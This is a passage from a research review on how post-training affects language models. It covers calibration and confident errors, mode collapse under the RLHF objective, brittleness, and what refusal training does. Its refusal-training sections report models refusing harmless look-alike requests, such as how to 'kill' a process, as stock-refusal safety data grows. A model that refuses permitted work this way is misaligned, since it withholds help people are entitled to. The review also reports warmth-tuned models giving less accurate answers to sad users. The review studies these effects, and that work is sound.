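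Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, found a similar loss on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The base Qwen3-14B model's sampled answers all had the same meaning for 1.0% of the questions, and this rose to 28.5% after tuning. On those questions, the entropy is zero whether the answer is right or wrong, so the AUROC must be 0.5. The share of such questions varied with the model and the training recipe. It was 5.5% for a tuned Llama model with 3 billion parameters and only 0.5% for Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama 3.1 8B.

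### The chat format and the training stages

The chat format, rather than the changed weights, could be causing the rise in confident errors. To check, Huang and colleagues also tested three tuned models with plain prompts, with the question after "Q:" and a blank after "A:".

| Model | Confident errors, base | Tuned, chat format | Tuned, plain prompt | Share of the increase that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
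| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 | 51% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 637 | 108 | 15% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 | 34% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the weights account for most of the increase, because the tuned models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base models without the chat format. But when the increase is measured as a difference rather than a ratio, removing the chat format eliminated about half of it in Mistral and most of it in the other two models.

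The test also changed more than the format, because the base models' prompt contained an instruction and two worked examples that the plain prompt lacked. The weights clearly have some effect, but this comparison can't measure how much.

Confident errors fell when the chat format was removed, even though a bare question and answer is less like the post-training data than a chat message is. This is evidence against the idea that an unfamiliar format makes tuned models more confidently wrong.

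Huang and colleagues tested Tülu 3 as a base model and after SFT, DPO and RLVR to see which stage of training matters. Its answers stayed about three tokens long, so length could not distort the measured confidence much.

| Stage | Confident errors | Share of confident answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 63 | 4% |
| SFT | 258 | 8% |
| DPO | 621 | 12% |
| RLVR | 852 | 13% |

Every stage added confident errors. The last stage, RLVR, raised their number by 37% but hardly changed the share of confident answers that were wrong, because confident right answers also increased. Safety data is unlikely to have caused that rise, since RLVR rewards checkable answers, but the comparison cannot isolate the effect of safety data in the SFT and DPO stages.

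A second sequence, built on an older Mistral model, is harder to interpret. Confident errors fell from 186 in the base model to 13 after SFT, then rose to 655 after DPO. The SFT model answered in sentences of about 11 tokens, and their varied wording lowered the geometric mean. With a threshold of 0.80, the SFT model made slightly more confident errors than the base model (1,473 against 1,341). The DPO model's answers were 30 or 40 tokens long, so the probability of the name itself had little weight in its score.

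### Why rewards push confidence up

Suppose that a model can't tell a group of questions apart, and that one answer is right for 70% of them and another for 30%. The pretraining loss is lowest when the model gives the first answer a probability of 0.7. If training instead gives a reward of 1 for each right answer, the expected reward is

0.7p + 0.3(1 − p)

where p is the probability of the first answer. This is highest at p = 1, so the reward favours certainty even though the answer will be wrong 30% of the time. Even with a KL penalty, a starting probability of 0.7 and a β of 0.1, the best value of p is about 0.99.

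*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) develops the pretraining half of this argument. If a base model were right only 60% of the time when its confidence was 70%, it could lower its loss by putting less probability on the answers it rates most likely. Pretraining should make that improvement, provided the model can predict which answer it will give before it starts writing. The paper proves that a model is calibrated exactly when no such improvement remains, but only partly proves that pretraining reaches that point.

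Researchers tested calibration in over 650 experiments on trivia and mathematics, with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They sampled 50 answers to each question and measured the model's confidence as the share that had the most common meaning. Base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated. Many of the tuned models were poorly calibrated, usually because they were too confident. In one Mistral family, the base and SFT versions were better calibrated than the DPO version.

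This seems to conflict with the Tülu 3 results, where SFT quadrupled the confident errors. SFT uses the same kind of loss as pretraining, but the argument implies calibration only on questions like those in the training data. If the SFT examples are mostly confident, correct answers, a model can be calibrated on similar questions but still overconfident on questions about an obscure author.

Reasoning before answering also distorts measures of a model's confidence. Base models that wrote out their reasoning on school mathematics were underconfident, because their most common answer was nearly always right but often made up only a modest share of the 50 samples. The probability of the final token can instead be too high. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) reports that on a test of common sense, the final decision had a probability above 0.99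 in over 97% of the responses sampled before reinforcement learning, so rewarding the best of those responses could not teach the model to express doubt.

### A result in the other direction

Tuning does not always make calibration worse. *Resisting Correction* (Cataneo, 2026) reports that tuning cut Llama 3.2 3B's expected calibration error on 500 school mathematics problems from 0.65 to 0.28. The paper does not specify which kind of confidence these figures are based on. Its main experiments use the confidence the model states, and it separately reports almost no correlation (0.035) between the base model's token probabilities and the correctness of its answers.

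An improvement like this could come from accuracy alone. If a model always claimed to be 90% sure, its ECE would be 0.65 when it got 25% of the problems right and 0.28 when it got 62% right, but its confidence would be useless for spotting errors in both cases. This explanation is plausible because small base models often do badly on these problems, but testing it would require an AUROC for each version.

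Cataneo's main finding shows how much stated confidence depends on the wording of the request. Each prompt included an outside estimate that the answer was probably wrong, putting confidence in it at 25%. The tuned model reported that figure when ordered to, but gave an average of 65% when asked in ordinary conversation how confident it was.

*Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) compares calibration before and after fine-tuning in several models that handle both images and text, and finds no consistent change. This is another reason not to generalise from the five pairs.

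### Repairing the numbers

Even an overconfident model may be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, tested five tuned models on seven tasks, including news classification, common sense, mathematics and trivia. For classification, they measured confidence as the chosen label's share of the total probability of all the labels. For open questions, they asked the model whether its own answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The models' average AUROC ranged from 0.75 to 0.81, so their confidence helped considerably in telling right answers from wrong ones.

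They then trained the tuned Qwen3-4B model further in three ways, using the same data each time.

| Further training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

SFT improved both measures of confidence. Reinforcement learning and DPO slightly lowered the expected calibration error, which Xie and colleagues attribute to higher accuracy, but did not help the model separate right answers from wrong ones.

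Xie and colleagues let each model look up documents for a trivia question only when its confidence fell below a threshold. When they raised the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, the original model's use of documents rose only from 25% to 31% of questions, because its confidence was almost always close to 0 or 1. After SFT, the same change raised the share from 2% to 84%, because the model's confidence now usually fell between these extremes. Graceful degradation requires this kind of graded confidence.

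Developers can also rescale a model's confidence without retraining it. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) reports that, in one case, fitting a single scaling factor on labelled answers cut expected calibration error (ECE) from 21.8% to 4.1%. In *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025), GPT-4o gave a raw confidence of exactly 1.0 on 22.7% of questions in a general knowledge test. After recalibration, its ECE was at most 4.8% on every test.

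A very low ECE after such a repair can be misleading. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) reports that, on a text-rating task, refitting GPT-5-mini's stated confidence lowered its ECE from 0.624 to 0.005. The Brier score (average squared error) was then 0.130. A model that was right 15% of the time would score about the same by stating 15% confidence in every answer. The refitted confidence may therefore have carried almost no information about which ratings were wrong.

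Repairing calibration also requires labelled answers, which come from familiar questions. Xie and colleagues trained and tested on the same seven tasks, and they warn that the model's confidence may be unreliable on unfamiliar ones. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* reports a more encouraging result, that SFT models stayed better calibrated than reinforcement-learning models even on off-distribution tests. But a developer who rescales a model's confidence using familiar questions has no guarantee that the rescaling will work on unfamiliar ones, where users most need to know that the model may be wrong.

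### Information that does not reach the answer

A model's internal activity can hold information that its answers do not reflect. Researchers look for it with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on this activity. Huang and colleagues trained probes to separate confident right answers from confident wrong ones. In the middle and late layers, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.81 on the base Mistral model and 0.77 to 0.80 on a version after long DPO training. The probes could still detect errors after DPO, even though the model's output probabilities had become less reliable.

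*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) studied this gap by asking six base models and their tuned versions to judge whether German texts, such as chat messages and newspaper articles, came from a person or an AI. Probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers did not. The models often ranked human texts as more AI-like than AI texts.

Laubrock measured sensitivity as

d′ = √2 · z(AUROC)

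where z converts a probability into standard deviations on a normal curve. Guessing gives a d′ of 0. Tuning lowered the average d′ of the answers by 0.34, which for a model that had been guessing would mean a fall in AUROC from 0.50 to about 0.40.

The prompt also gave the share of texts that came from an AI. Raising that share from 20% to 80% should raise the log-odds of an "AI" answer by ln 16, or 2.77. The log-odds shifted by less than this in the base models and by more in most of the tuned models, so tuning changed how strongly the models reacted to evidence as well as how well they judged the texts.

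In a second task, the models judged negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model, but several base models answered badly, and tuning fixed this. Tuning can therefore either damage or repair the link between what a model represents and what it answers.

A small amount of data can change that link. Laubrock fine-tuned a base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, both with and without about 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of who wrote a news text. Adding the judgments improved the model's answers on newspaper and textbook texts but reversed them on chat messages, while the probes' results on the texts themselves hardly changed. Safety data is also a small part of the training mix, so it could plausibly alter how a model expresses doubt, but Laubrock did not test that. Judging who wrote a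 text also differs from judging one's own errors.

### Is it tuning or size?

Larger models often go through more tuning, but size cannot explain a loss of warning signs within a matched pair. Nakkiran and colleagues also found no link between accuracy and calibration in base models that answered directly. Even those with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated.

Model size seems to affect how errors build up within a long answer. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) had models write long factual answers and used another model with web search to check each claim. In the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, a false or unsupported claim was 1.08 times as likely after another such claim as after a supported one, compared with 1.71 times in the 8-billion-parameter model.

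Larger models made fewer unsupported claims overall, although the paper's title suggests that they are less reliable. As size increased, the chance of an unsupported claim after a supported one fell from 74% to 29%. The chance after an unsupported claim, calculated by multiplying by the ratios, fell from about 80% to 50%. The larger models' errors were more clustered, however, so a long answer could start well and then go wrong for several claims in a row.

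The warning also weakened within these runs of errors. Semantic entropy was about 30% lower on later unsupported claims than on the first in a run. For example, once a biography names the wrong university, an invented degree and professor follow naturally from it, and semantic entropy is lower for them. A reader or program that misses the first error therefore gets a weaker warning about the rest.

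Chakrabarti's experiment included only tuned models, so it shows an effect of size among them but can't show whether tuning adds to that effect. Running the same test on base models would show whether errors cluster in the same way before tuning, though it would be difficult because base models often drift off the question in long answers.

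## Does a narrower range of outputs make a model more brittle?

A tuned model often gives much the same answer each time someone repeats a question. Researchers call this mode collapse when many other answers would also be acceptable. The argument that tuning makes failures more abrupt depends on the assumption that a narrowed model also loses accuracy faster as its inputs become more unusual.

### Why RLHF favours a few responses

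Some narrowing follows from the RLHF objective itself. For a single prompt, training looks for the probabilities π(y) that maximise

Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

where R(y) is the reward for response y and π₀(y) is its probability under the starting model. The probabilities must add up to 1. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) handles this constraint with a Lagrange multiplier, λ, and sets the derivative for each response to zero:

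R(y) − β ( log( π(y) / π₀(y) ) + 1 ) − λ = 0

Solving for π(y) gives the best possible distribution:

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp( R(y) / β ) / Z

Z is the sum of π₀(y) · exp(R(y) / β) over all responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. At the optimum, each response's probability is proportional to its starting probability times an exponential of its reward.

Suppose the starting model gives three responses probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. With β at 1, the three products are 1.36, 0.49 and 0.20. Dividing each by their total, 2.05, gives the second row of this table.

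| | First response | Second response | Third response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| β = 1 | 66% | 24% | 10% |
| β = 0.25 | 92% | 7% | 1% |
| β = 0.1 | 99.6% | 0.4% | 0.002% |

The ratio between any two responses a and b shows why the effect is so strong:

π*(a) / π*(b) = ( π₀(a) / π₀(b) ) · exp( ( R(a) − R(b) ) / β )

A small β magnifies the difference in reward, and the exponential magnifies it again. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, conclude that common training settings make a narrow distribution the target, so a model that collapses may simply have learned what the objective rewards. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows that any model's shortfall from the best possible score equals exactly β · KL(π ‖ π*), so raising the score always moves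 the model closer to π*.

If all three responses earn the same reward, the exponentials cancel and the probabilities stay at 50%, 30% and 20% whatever the value of β. This matters for RLVR, which usually gives every correct answer the same reward. If the first two responses are correct and the third is wrong, a very small β gives 62.5%, 37.5% and almost zero, so the model has become narrower only by dropping its wrong answer. But GX-Chen and colleagues point out that equal rewards also preserve any imbalance in the starting model, so a correct solution that was a thousand times rarer than another correct one stays a thousand times rarer.

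*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to argue that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because every response that the starting model allows keeps some probability. The remaining probability can be too small to matter, however. In 16 samples, the third response has a 97% chance of appearing at least once under the starting model, but only about a 10% chance at the optimum for β = 0.25. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the pressure toward collapse to the reward term, which the KL penalty only opposes.

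The formula describes the optimum of the training objective, but real training may stop well short of it. At the β of 0.01 that Touvron and colleagues used for some Llama 2 models, an extra half point of reward would multiply a response's relative odds by e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹. Since tuned models still vary their answers, either training stops early or good responses receive almost equal rewards. The objective also covers only training prompts, so the formula doesn't predict how narrow the model's outputs will be on other prompts.

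### The dispute over RLHF

Much of the early discussion of mode collapse came from *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post from the AI safety company Conjecture by a researcher writing as Janus. It compared davinci, OpenAI's original GPT-3 base model, with a tuned model called text-davinci-002. When Janus asked the tuned model "Are bugs real?", it kept replying that there was no one answer, often giving its next token a probability above 99%. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, it strongly favoured 97, while davinci spread its choices fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42.

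Janus also tried raising the sampling temperature, which flattens the token probabilities. A temperature of 1.4 made little difference, and 1.9 soon produced nonsense. The tuned model was evidently not just a base model sampled at a lower temperature.

In one example from *Mysteries of mode collapse*, Janus asked for stories, in the style of an anonymous web forum, about a lawyer whom an AI system had hired. In almost every version, the narrator soon walked out. Such stories were probably very different from the tuning data, so Janus inferred that the collapse extended to prompts unlike that data.

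The post originally attributed mode collapse to RLHF. Within two weeks, Janus published *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, which reported that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. A comment on the correction cites OpenAI's description of the method, which was supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on model outputs that people had rated 7 out of 7. Some of those outputs came from earlier tuned models. If any of those models had been trained with RLHF, text-davinci-002 might have learned to reproduce its effects, so the correction weakens the case against RLHF but doesn't rule out RLHF as a cause.

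Another Conjecture post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (2023), tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. The preference for 97 disappeared. Across four prompts asking for random numbers, the base model's answers were not consistently more varied than those of the tuned models. The lawyer story also looked like weaker evidence, because six of ten completions from davinci, the base model, had someone leaving and three more got stuck in repetition. But the test used a temperature of 0.3, which narrows any model's outputs, so it doesn't show that davinci would end the story this way at an ordinary temperature.

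Two of the four number prompts imitated a programming session, where even text-davinci-002 had given varied numbers. A commenter objected more broadly that the spread of next-token probabilities can miss the kind of sameness people notice. Stories may use different words throughout and still all end at a wedding. Janus had heard of a real case from Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher. OpenAI had accidentally trained a model too hard to produce positive sentiment, and the model's stories ended in wedding parties whatever the prompt.

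### Where the variety goes

Later studies compare the meanings of whole answers and use models with published checkpoints. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 15 tasks. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt, converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and measured diversity as the average distance between pairs of answers. The table gives the change in diversity at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

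| Branch | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Nearly all of the Think branch's loss of diversity came during SFT, when it learned from the outputs of just two other models. The Instruct branch had more varied SFT data, and its loss was spread more evenly across SFT and DPO. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the data, but the Instruct branch also started from the Think model after SFT, and its second round of SFT recovered some of the diversity that the first had removed. Comparing the two branches therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the data.

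The models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model seem to contradict the formula, especially as their training had no KL penalty to limit the narrowing. But their accuracy also changed little. They solved 50–61% of GSM8K school mathematics problems on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. Reinforcement learning may have preserved variety on such tasks partly because it changed the models less.

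Losing variety can also be an improvement, because removing wrong answers makes a set of answers more alike. On GSM8K, about 8 of the base model's 16 answers were right, compared with about 15 of 16 for the tuned models. Karouzos and colleagues separated out this effect by measuring diversity among correct answers only. By that measure, less than 10% of the loss of diversity remained on one programming test, 57–64% on mathematics, and 83% on following precise formatting instructions. The share of the loss that comes from dropping errors therefore depends heavily on the task.

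In some tasks variety is part of the correct answer. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked models to choose at random with stated probabilities, such as 70% for A and 30% for B. They made 200 separate requests for each of five targets and measured the total variation distance:

TV = ½ Σ | share of answers − target share |

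A model that always says "heads" for a fair coin has a distance of 0.5. In the OLMo 2 family, the average distance rose from 0.236 in the base model to 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after RLVR. Because each training stage builds on the previous one, these figures do not measure the effect of DPO or RLVR alone. Base models were also poor at the task, and those from Llama, Mistral and Qwen failed on both uneven five-option targets. Tuning raised the average distance in all three families, although the tuned Llama model did better than its base version on the 70/30 choice.

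Jang and colleagues then took the difference between the tuned and base weights and added a fraction α of it to the base model. This let them vary the amount of tuning while keeping the prompt fixed.

| | α = 0 (base) | α = 1 (tuned) | α = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, SFT | 0.236 | 0.317 | 0.410 |
| Qwen2.5, fully tuned | 0.198 | 0.459 | 0.519 |

Applying more of the update made sampling worse in both families. For OLMo 2, the last quarter-step worsened it more than the entire original update did, but Qwen2.5 showed no such acceleration. Further pretraining on code did not worsen Qwen's sampling, so not all extra training causes the problem.

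### Preferences already in the base model

In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue that pretraining creates the favourite answers and tuning only exposes and strengthens them. They fine-tuned a Llama base model on about 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of which concerned the five test topics. The model then wrote 100 metaphors for each topic. It showed a clear favourite image for four of the five, such as a river for time, although the fine-tuning data contained none of these images.

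Fortier and colleagues next added one metaphor for each topic. When it used the image the model already favoured, that image appeared in 48–92% of the new metaphors. When it used the sixth-ranked image, that image appeared in only 1–12%. The model did not learn food images, such as time as a sandwich, from one example. Fortier and colleagues conclude that SFT can amplify a preference but not introduce one. This is too strong, because five to seven copies of the sandwich metaphor were enough to teach it.

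Base models could also converge on a single image. When a prompt opened with "Sure! Happy to help", Llama's base model compared time to a river in 87% of its metaphors, and Olmo 3's base model compared it to a thief in 85%. Their metaphors were more varied with a plain prompt. This is good evidence that a base model can have a narrow distribution that the right prompt brings out. It is weaker evidence that ordinary web text created that distribution, since Olmo 3's developers had mixed instruction data into a late phase of pretraining. The most common image also sometimes changed between the base and tuned versions of Llama, so tuning can affect which image the model produces most often.

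Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026), in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, found a similar pattern in 15 random-choice tasks, such as naming a digit. They introduced each request in 100 ways, from playful to formal. The base models' most likely numbers varied greatly with the introduction. After SFT, the introduction had little effect, and nearly every version gave a distribution close to one that the base model had produced for some introduction. DPO and reinforcement learning then mostly concentrated probability further on that distribution's most likely options.

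A model that chooses 7 however someone words the request is a bad source of random digits, but it is also less sensitive to the wording than the base model. So a narrower range of outputs doesn't always make a model more brittle.

### From narrow to brittle

A model with a narrow range of outputs gives similar answers each time it sees the same prompt, but this does not necessarily make it brittle, which would mean that its answers get much worse when the prompt changes. A pocket calculator gives exactly one answer to each sum, and it is no less accurate on unusual sums.

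Narrowing could still make failures more abrupt if it makes the model's most likely answer even more likely. Suppose a question gets harder over five levels and has one right answer and one tempting wrong one. As the difficulty rises, the starting model gradually shifts probability from the right answer to the wrong one. Suppose also that tuning multiplies the log-odds of the right answer by five, equivalent to lowering the sampling temperature to 0.2.

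| Level of shift | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, chance of a right answer | 70% | 60% | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| Narrowed model, chance of a right answer | 99% | 88% | 50% | 12% | 1% |

The largest drop between levels is 10 points for the starting model and 38 for the narrowed one. Narrowing can therefore make failures more abrupt, but only if tuning leaves the crossover where it was. If tuning also strengthens the model's preference for right answers, the crossover may come much later or not at all. And if different questions cross over at different levels, average accuracy will still fall gradually. The base model would also switch suddenly if a user always took its most probable answer.

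The experiments do not show that narrower models generally lose accuracy faster. In Kirk and colleagues' work, RLHF models produced less varied outputs than SFT models but did better on unfamiliar inputs. The evidence is more mixed in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, in which Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) trained a Llama base model to summarise Reddit posts, then tested it on Reddit posts and news articles. The win rate is how often another language model preferred the trained model's summary to the reference.

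| Training | Diversity | Win rate, Reddit | Win rate, news | Fall in points | Fall as a share of the Reddit score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.46 | 59.6% | 36.1% | 23.5 | 39% |
| SFT, then ORPO | 0.32 | 61.0% | 35.3% | 25.7 | 42% |
| SFT, then DPO | 0.24 | 89.9% | 58.1% | 31.8 | 35% |

The fall in points grows as diversity shrinks, which fits the brittleness argument. But as a share of the starting score, the fall is smallest for DPO, the least varied of the three models, which also has by far the best score on news. A fourth model doesn't fit the pattern even in points. It was trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each response with others to the same prompt, and was less varied than the SFT model, but its win rate fell only from 62.6% to 58.8%.

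The training method changes much more than output diversity, so these comparisons cannot isolate the effect of diversity. Karouzos and colleagues also measured diversity only in the Llama model, and a single shift from Reddit to news cannot show whether performance drops abruptly or gradually.

Their narrowest models show how easily a judge can miss a collapse in diversity. The researchers trained them on news articles, labelling a larger model's summary of each article as better than the original summary. Diversity fell to 0.07–0.08, but the DPO version won 78.5% of comparisons on news. Articles about food, a Greek island and football all produced summaries that opened with "The article discusses". News was no longer unfamiliar to these models, so their high scores show that monotonous answers can be good, but not that they stay good under a shift.

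### Where narrowing does cause failures

Random choice is the clearest case. Some social scientists use language models as stand-ins for survey respondents, giving the model a description of a person and treating each reply as one sample of the answers such people would give. Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o 100 combinations of person and question, 50 times each, and got the same answer every time for 57 of them. Across 100 survey questions, the pooled replies had an average distance of 0.46 from the real results, compared with 0.22 when the researchers asked the model to estimate the whole distribution in one reply. The model could estimate the variety of opinion more accurately than it could reproduce it through individual answers.

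This failure can happen on ordinary inputs, such as a request to toss a coin. The model gets it wrong because its answers should vary across repeated requests and they don't vary enough. Jang and colleagues note that when each answer is rewarded on its own, repeating the best one is optimal, so training gives the model no reason to vary its answers.

A narrower range of outputs also makes repeated sampling less useful. Majority voting, which samples several answers and takes the most frequent one, is a common way to improve accuracy, but it works only if the model makes different mistakes each time. In the Olmo 3 experiments, voting raised the base model's GSM8K accuracy by 24 points and the Think model's by 0.4. The Think model had little room to improve, but the pattern also held in a fairer comparison on algebra, where two models each solved about 49% of the problems on the first attempt.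 The model with twice as much diversity among its correct answers gained 15 points from voting, and the other gained 7.

Voting made every model worse on TruthfulQA, because the most frequent answer was often the misconception that the question tends to elicit. On such questions, narrowing the range of outputs makes the error more consistent. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in RLVR, which often raises accuracy on a single attempt but lowers the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds.

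Tuned models are also worse at predicting arbitrary text. In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) measured the perplexity of Llama 2 and OLMo base models and their RLHF-trained versions on nine collections of text, including web pages, scientific papers, news and conversations with assistants. Perplexity is higher when a model gives lower probabilities to the words that come next. The RLHF models had higher perplexity even on conversations like those in their own tuning data. The gap remained after the researchers trained both kinds of model a little further on text from each collection.

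However, a narrower range of outputs cannot easily explain this result. When the RLHF models continued their own text, they gave the most probable token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with less than 0.7 for the base models. On human-written text, they spread probability over slightly more tokens than the base models did. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the collapse is limited to text the model generates itself. On human-written text, the problem seems to be that the RLHF models put probability on the wrong tokens rather than on too few.

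### An experiment that would settle it

Testing whether narrowing causes brittleness requires models that differ in variety but not in accuracy on familiar prompts. The formula for the RLHF optimum suggests a way to make them. GX-Chen and colleagues raise the reward of good but rare responses until they become as likely as a common good one. For a good response y and a common good response a, the new reward is

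R′(y) = R(a) + β log( π₀(a) / π₀(y) )

If the first two responses in the earlier example, with β at 0.25, were equally good and earned a reward of 1, while the third was wrong and earned 0, ordinary training would lead to probabilities of 62%, 37% and 0.5%. Raising the second response's reward to 1.13 would change these to 49.8%, 49.8% and 0.4%. The model's choice between the good answers would become more even, while its error rate would hardly change. The difference would be larger if the starting model favored one good answer more strongly.

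An experimenter could train several models from the same starting point and on the same prompts, applying this correction fully, partly or not at all. They would use the same safety data, if any, for every model, because refusals tend to be uniform and would lower measured diversity by themselves. After checking that the models are equally accurate on familiar prompts, they would test them on prompts that become less familiar in small steps. If the models with the least varied outputs showed the largest drop in accuracy from one step to the next, and this held across random seeds and kinds of shift, narrowing would be a likely cause of abrupt failure.

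## What refusal training does by itself

Refusal training can leave a model refusing some harmless requests and answering some harmful ones. If the model refuses requests that resemble its safety data, and this tendency fades as requests become less similar, it will wrongly refuse harmless requests close to the data and wrongly answer harmful ones far from it. Whether either error appears suddenly depends on how quickly the tendency to refuse fades.

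### Adding safety data in steps

In 2023, Meta's Llama 2 developers ran an early experiment that varied only the amount of safety data. They kept about 900,000 helpfulness examples fixed and trained six versions of the model, adding 0, 1, 10, 25, 50 or 100% of about 100,000 safety examples. Reward models scored each version's answers for safety and helpfulness. With more safety data, the average safety score rose considerably and the least safe answers gradually disappeared. The average helpfulness score stayed about the same.

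False refusals became more common, but nearly all of the increase was on harmless prompts that looked dangerous. They remained rare on ordinary prompts, even with all the safety data included in training. Accuracy may still have fallen even though the helpfulness score was stable, because a reward model can score a polished wrong answer above a correct one.

*Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) reports a smaller but more revealing version of this test. Kim and Kim fine-tuned base models, so that a developer's earlier safety training could not affect the results, on a mix of 1,024 ordinary examples and some safety examples. They wrote the safety responses in three ways: a stock refusal such as "I'm unable to assist with that request", an explanation of the harm without a refusal, or both. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B failed to give a proper answer to harmless prompts that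 look harmful, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process.

| Safety examples | Stock refusal only | Explanation only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 54% | 35% | 60% |
| 512 | 68% | 29% | 63% |
| 1,024 | 75% | 33% | 64% |
| 2,048 | 82% | 34% | 66% |

Each doubling of the stock refusals raised the false refusal rate by 7 to 14 points, without a sudden jump. Safety hardly improved over the same range, because the model trained on 256 stock refusals already answered only 2–3% of harmful requests. But Kim and Kim did not test a version without safety data, so their results don't show the change from 0 to 256 examples, which may have been the largest.

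These figures also overstate how often the models refused outright, because the judge counted any answer with a disclaimer or ethical caution as a refusal. By the same measure, Meta's own tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B failed on only 17% of the prompts. A developer with much more varied data can evidently avoid most of the problem.

Two other experiments showed a similar trade-off. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025), adding safety examples brought diminishing gains in safety and noticeably more false refusals. *DataRx* (2026) reports that safer models generally refused more harmless prompts, but that adding safety data sometimes made models less safe. This happened with examples from BeaverTails, a public collection, perhaps because many were noisy. The content of the safety data can therefore matter more than the amount.

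### How a fixed opening causes false refusals

Kim and Kim looked for the part of a stock refusal that makes a model properly answer fewer harmless look-alikes. When they put "Thank you for asking!" at the start of every explanation in the safety data, Llama properly answered 45% of the look-alikes, compared with 65% without the phrase and 40% with a stock refusal in its place. The phrase refuses nothing, but it lowered the rate nearly as much as a refusal did. When the researchers used 15 different refusal statements instead of a fixed one, Llama properly answered 55%.

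Repetition in the training data therefore seems to cause much of the problem. If every response to a harmful request begins the same way, the model can learn to produce that opening whenever a request contains an alarming word, without learning what makes a request harmful.

To test this link to single words, they added stock refusals only to responses whose requests contained a chosen word, about 51 of the 256. When the refusals were paired with "shoot", proper answers to harmless prompts containing that word fell from 88% to 72%, but they stayed at 88–90% when the refusals were paired with a different word. The result for "money" is less convincing, because proper answers fell from 60% to 36% when the refusals were paired with "money" but also fell to 42% when they were paired with any of the other four words. With 50 test prompts per word, the difference between 36% and 42% is three prompts.

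### A change of manner can reduce accuracy

A polite opening is only a change of manner, but it affected which requests the model answered, and manner can also affect whether the answers are true. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) took 3,667 pairs of messages from real conversations with language models and rewrote the replies to sound warmer while keeping the same content. They fine-tuned five models, from Llama 8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten pairs and tested them on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions.

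The warm models' error rates were on average 7.43 percentage points higher than the original models', a relative increase of about 60%. The original models got between 4% and 35% of questions wrong, depending on the task. The warm models also wrote shorter replies, but the increase was still 6.99 points after the researchers controlled for length.

Fine-tuning in general did not cause the errors. Ibrahim and colleagues trained two of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. Those models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher to 13 points lower than before the training, and were consistently lower than the warm models'.

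Warmth training also made accuracy more sensitive to how a question was asked. The accuracy gap between warm and original models was 6.8 points on plain questions and 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. Adding sadness therefore reduced accuracy more in the warm models, but these two conditions don't show whether errors would rise gradually or suddenly as messages became sadder.

This was not safety training, but it shows that a narrow change in how a model talks can make it less accurate while it refuses harmful requests about as often as before. The warm models also scored about the same as the originals on GSM8K and on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, except for one small model that did worse on MMLU. Similar scores on such tests are therefore weak evidence that safety data leaves factual reliability intact.

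### Refusing what resembles a harmful request

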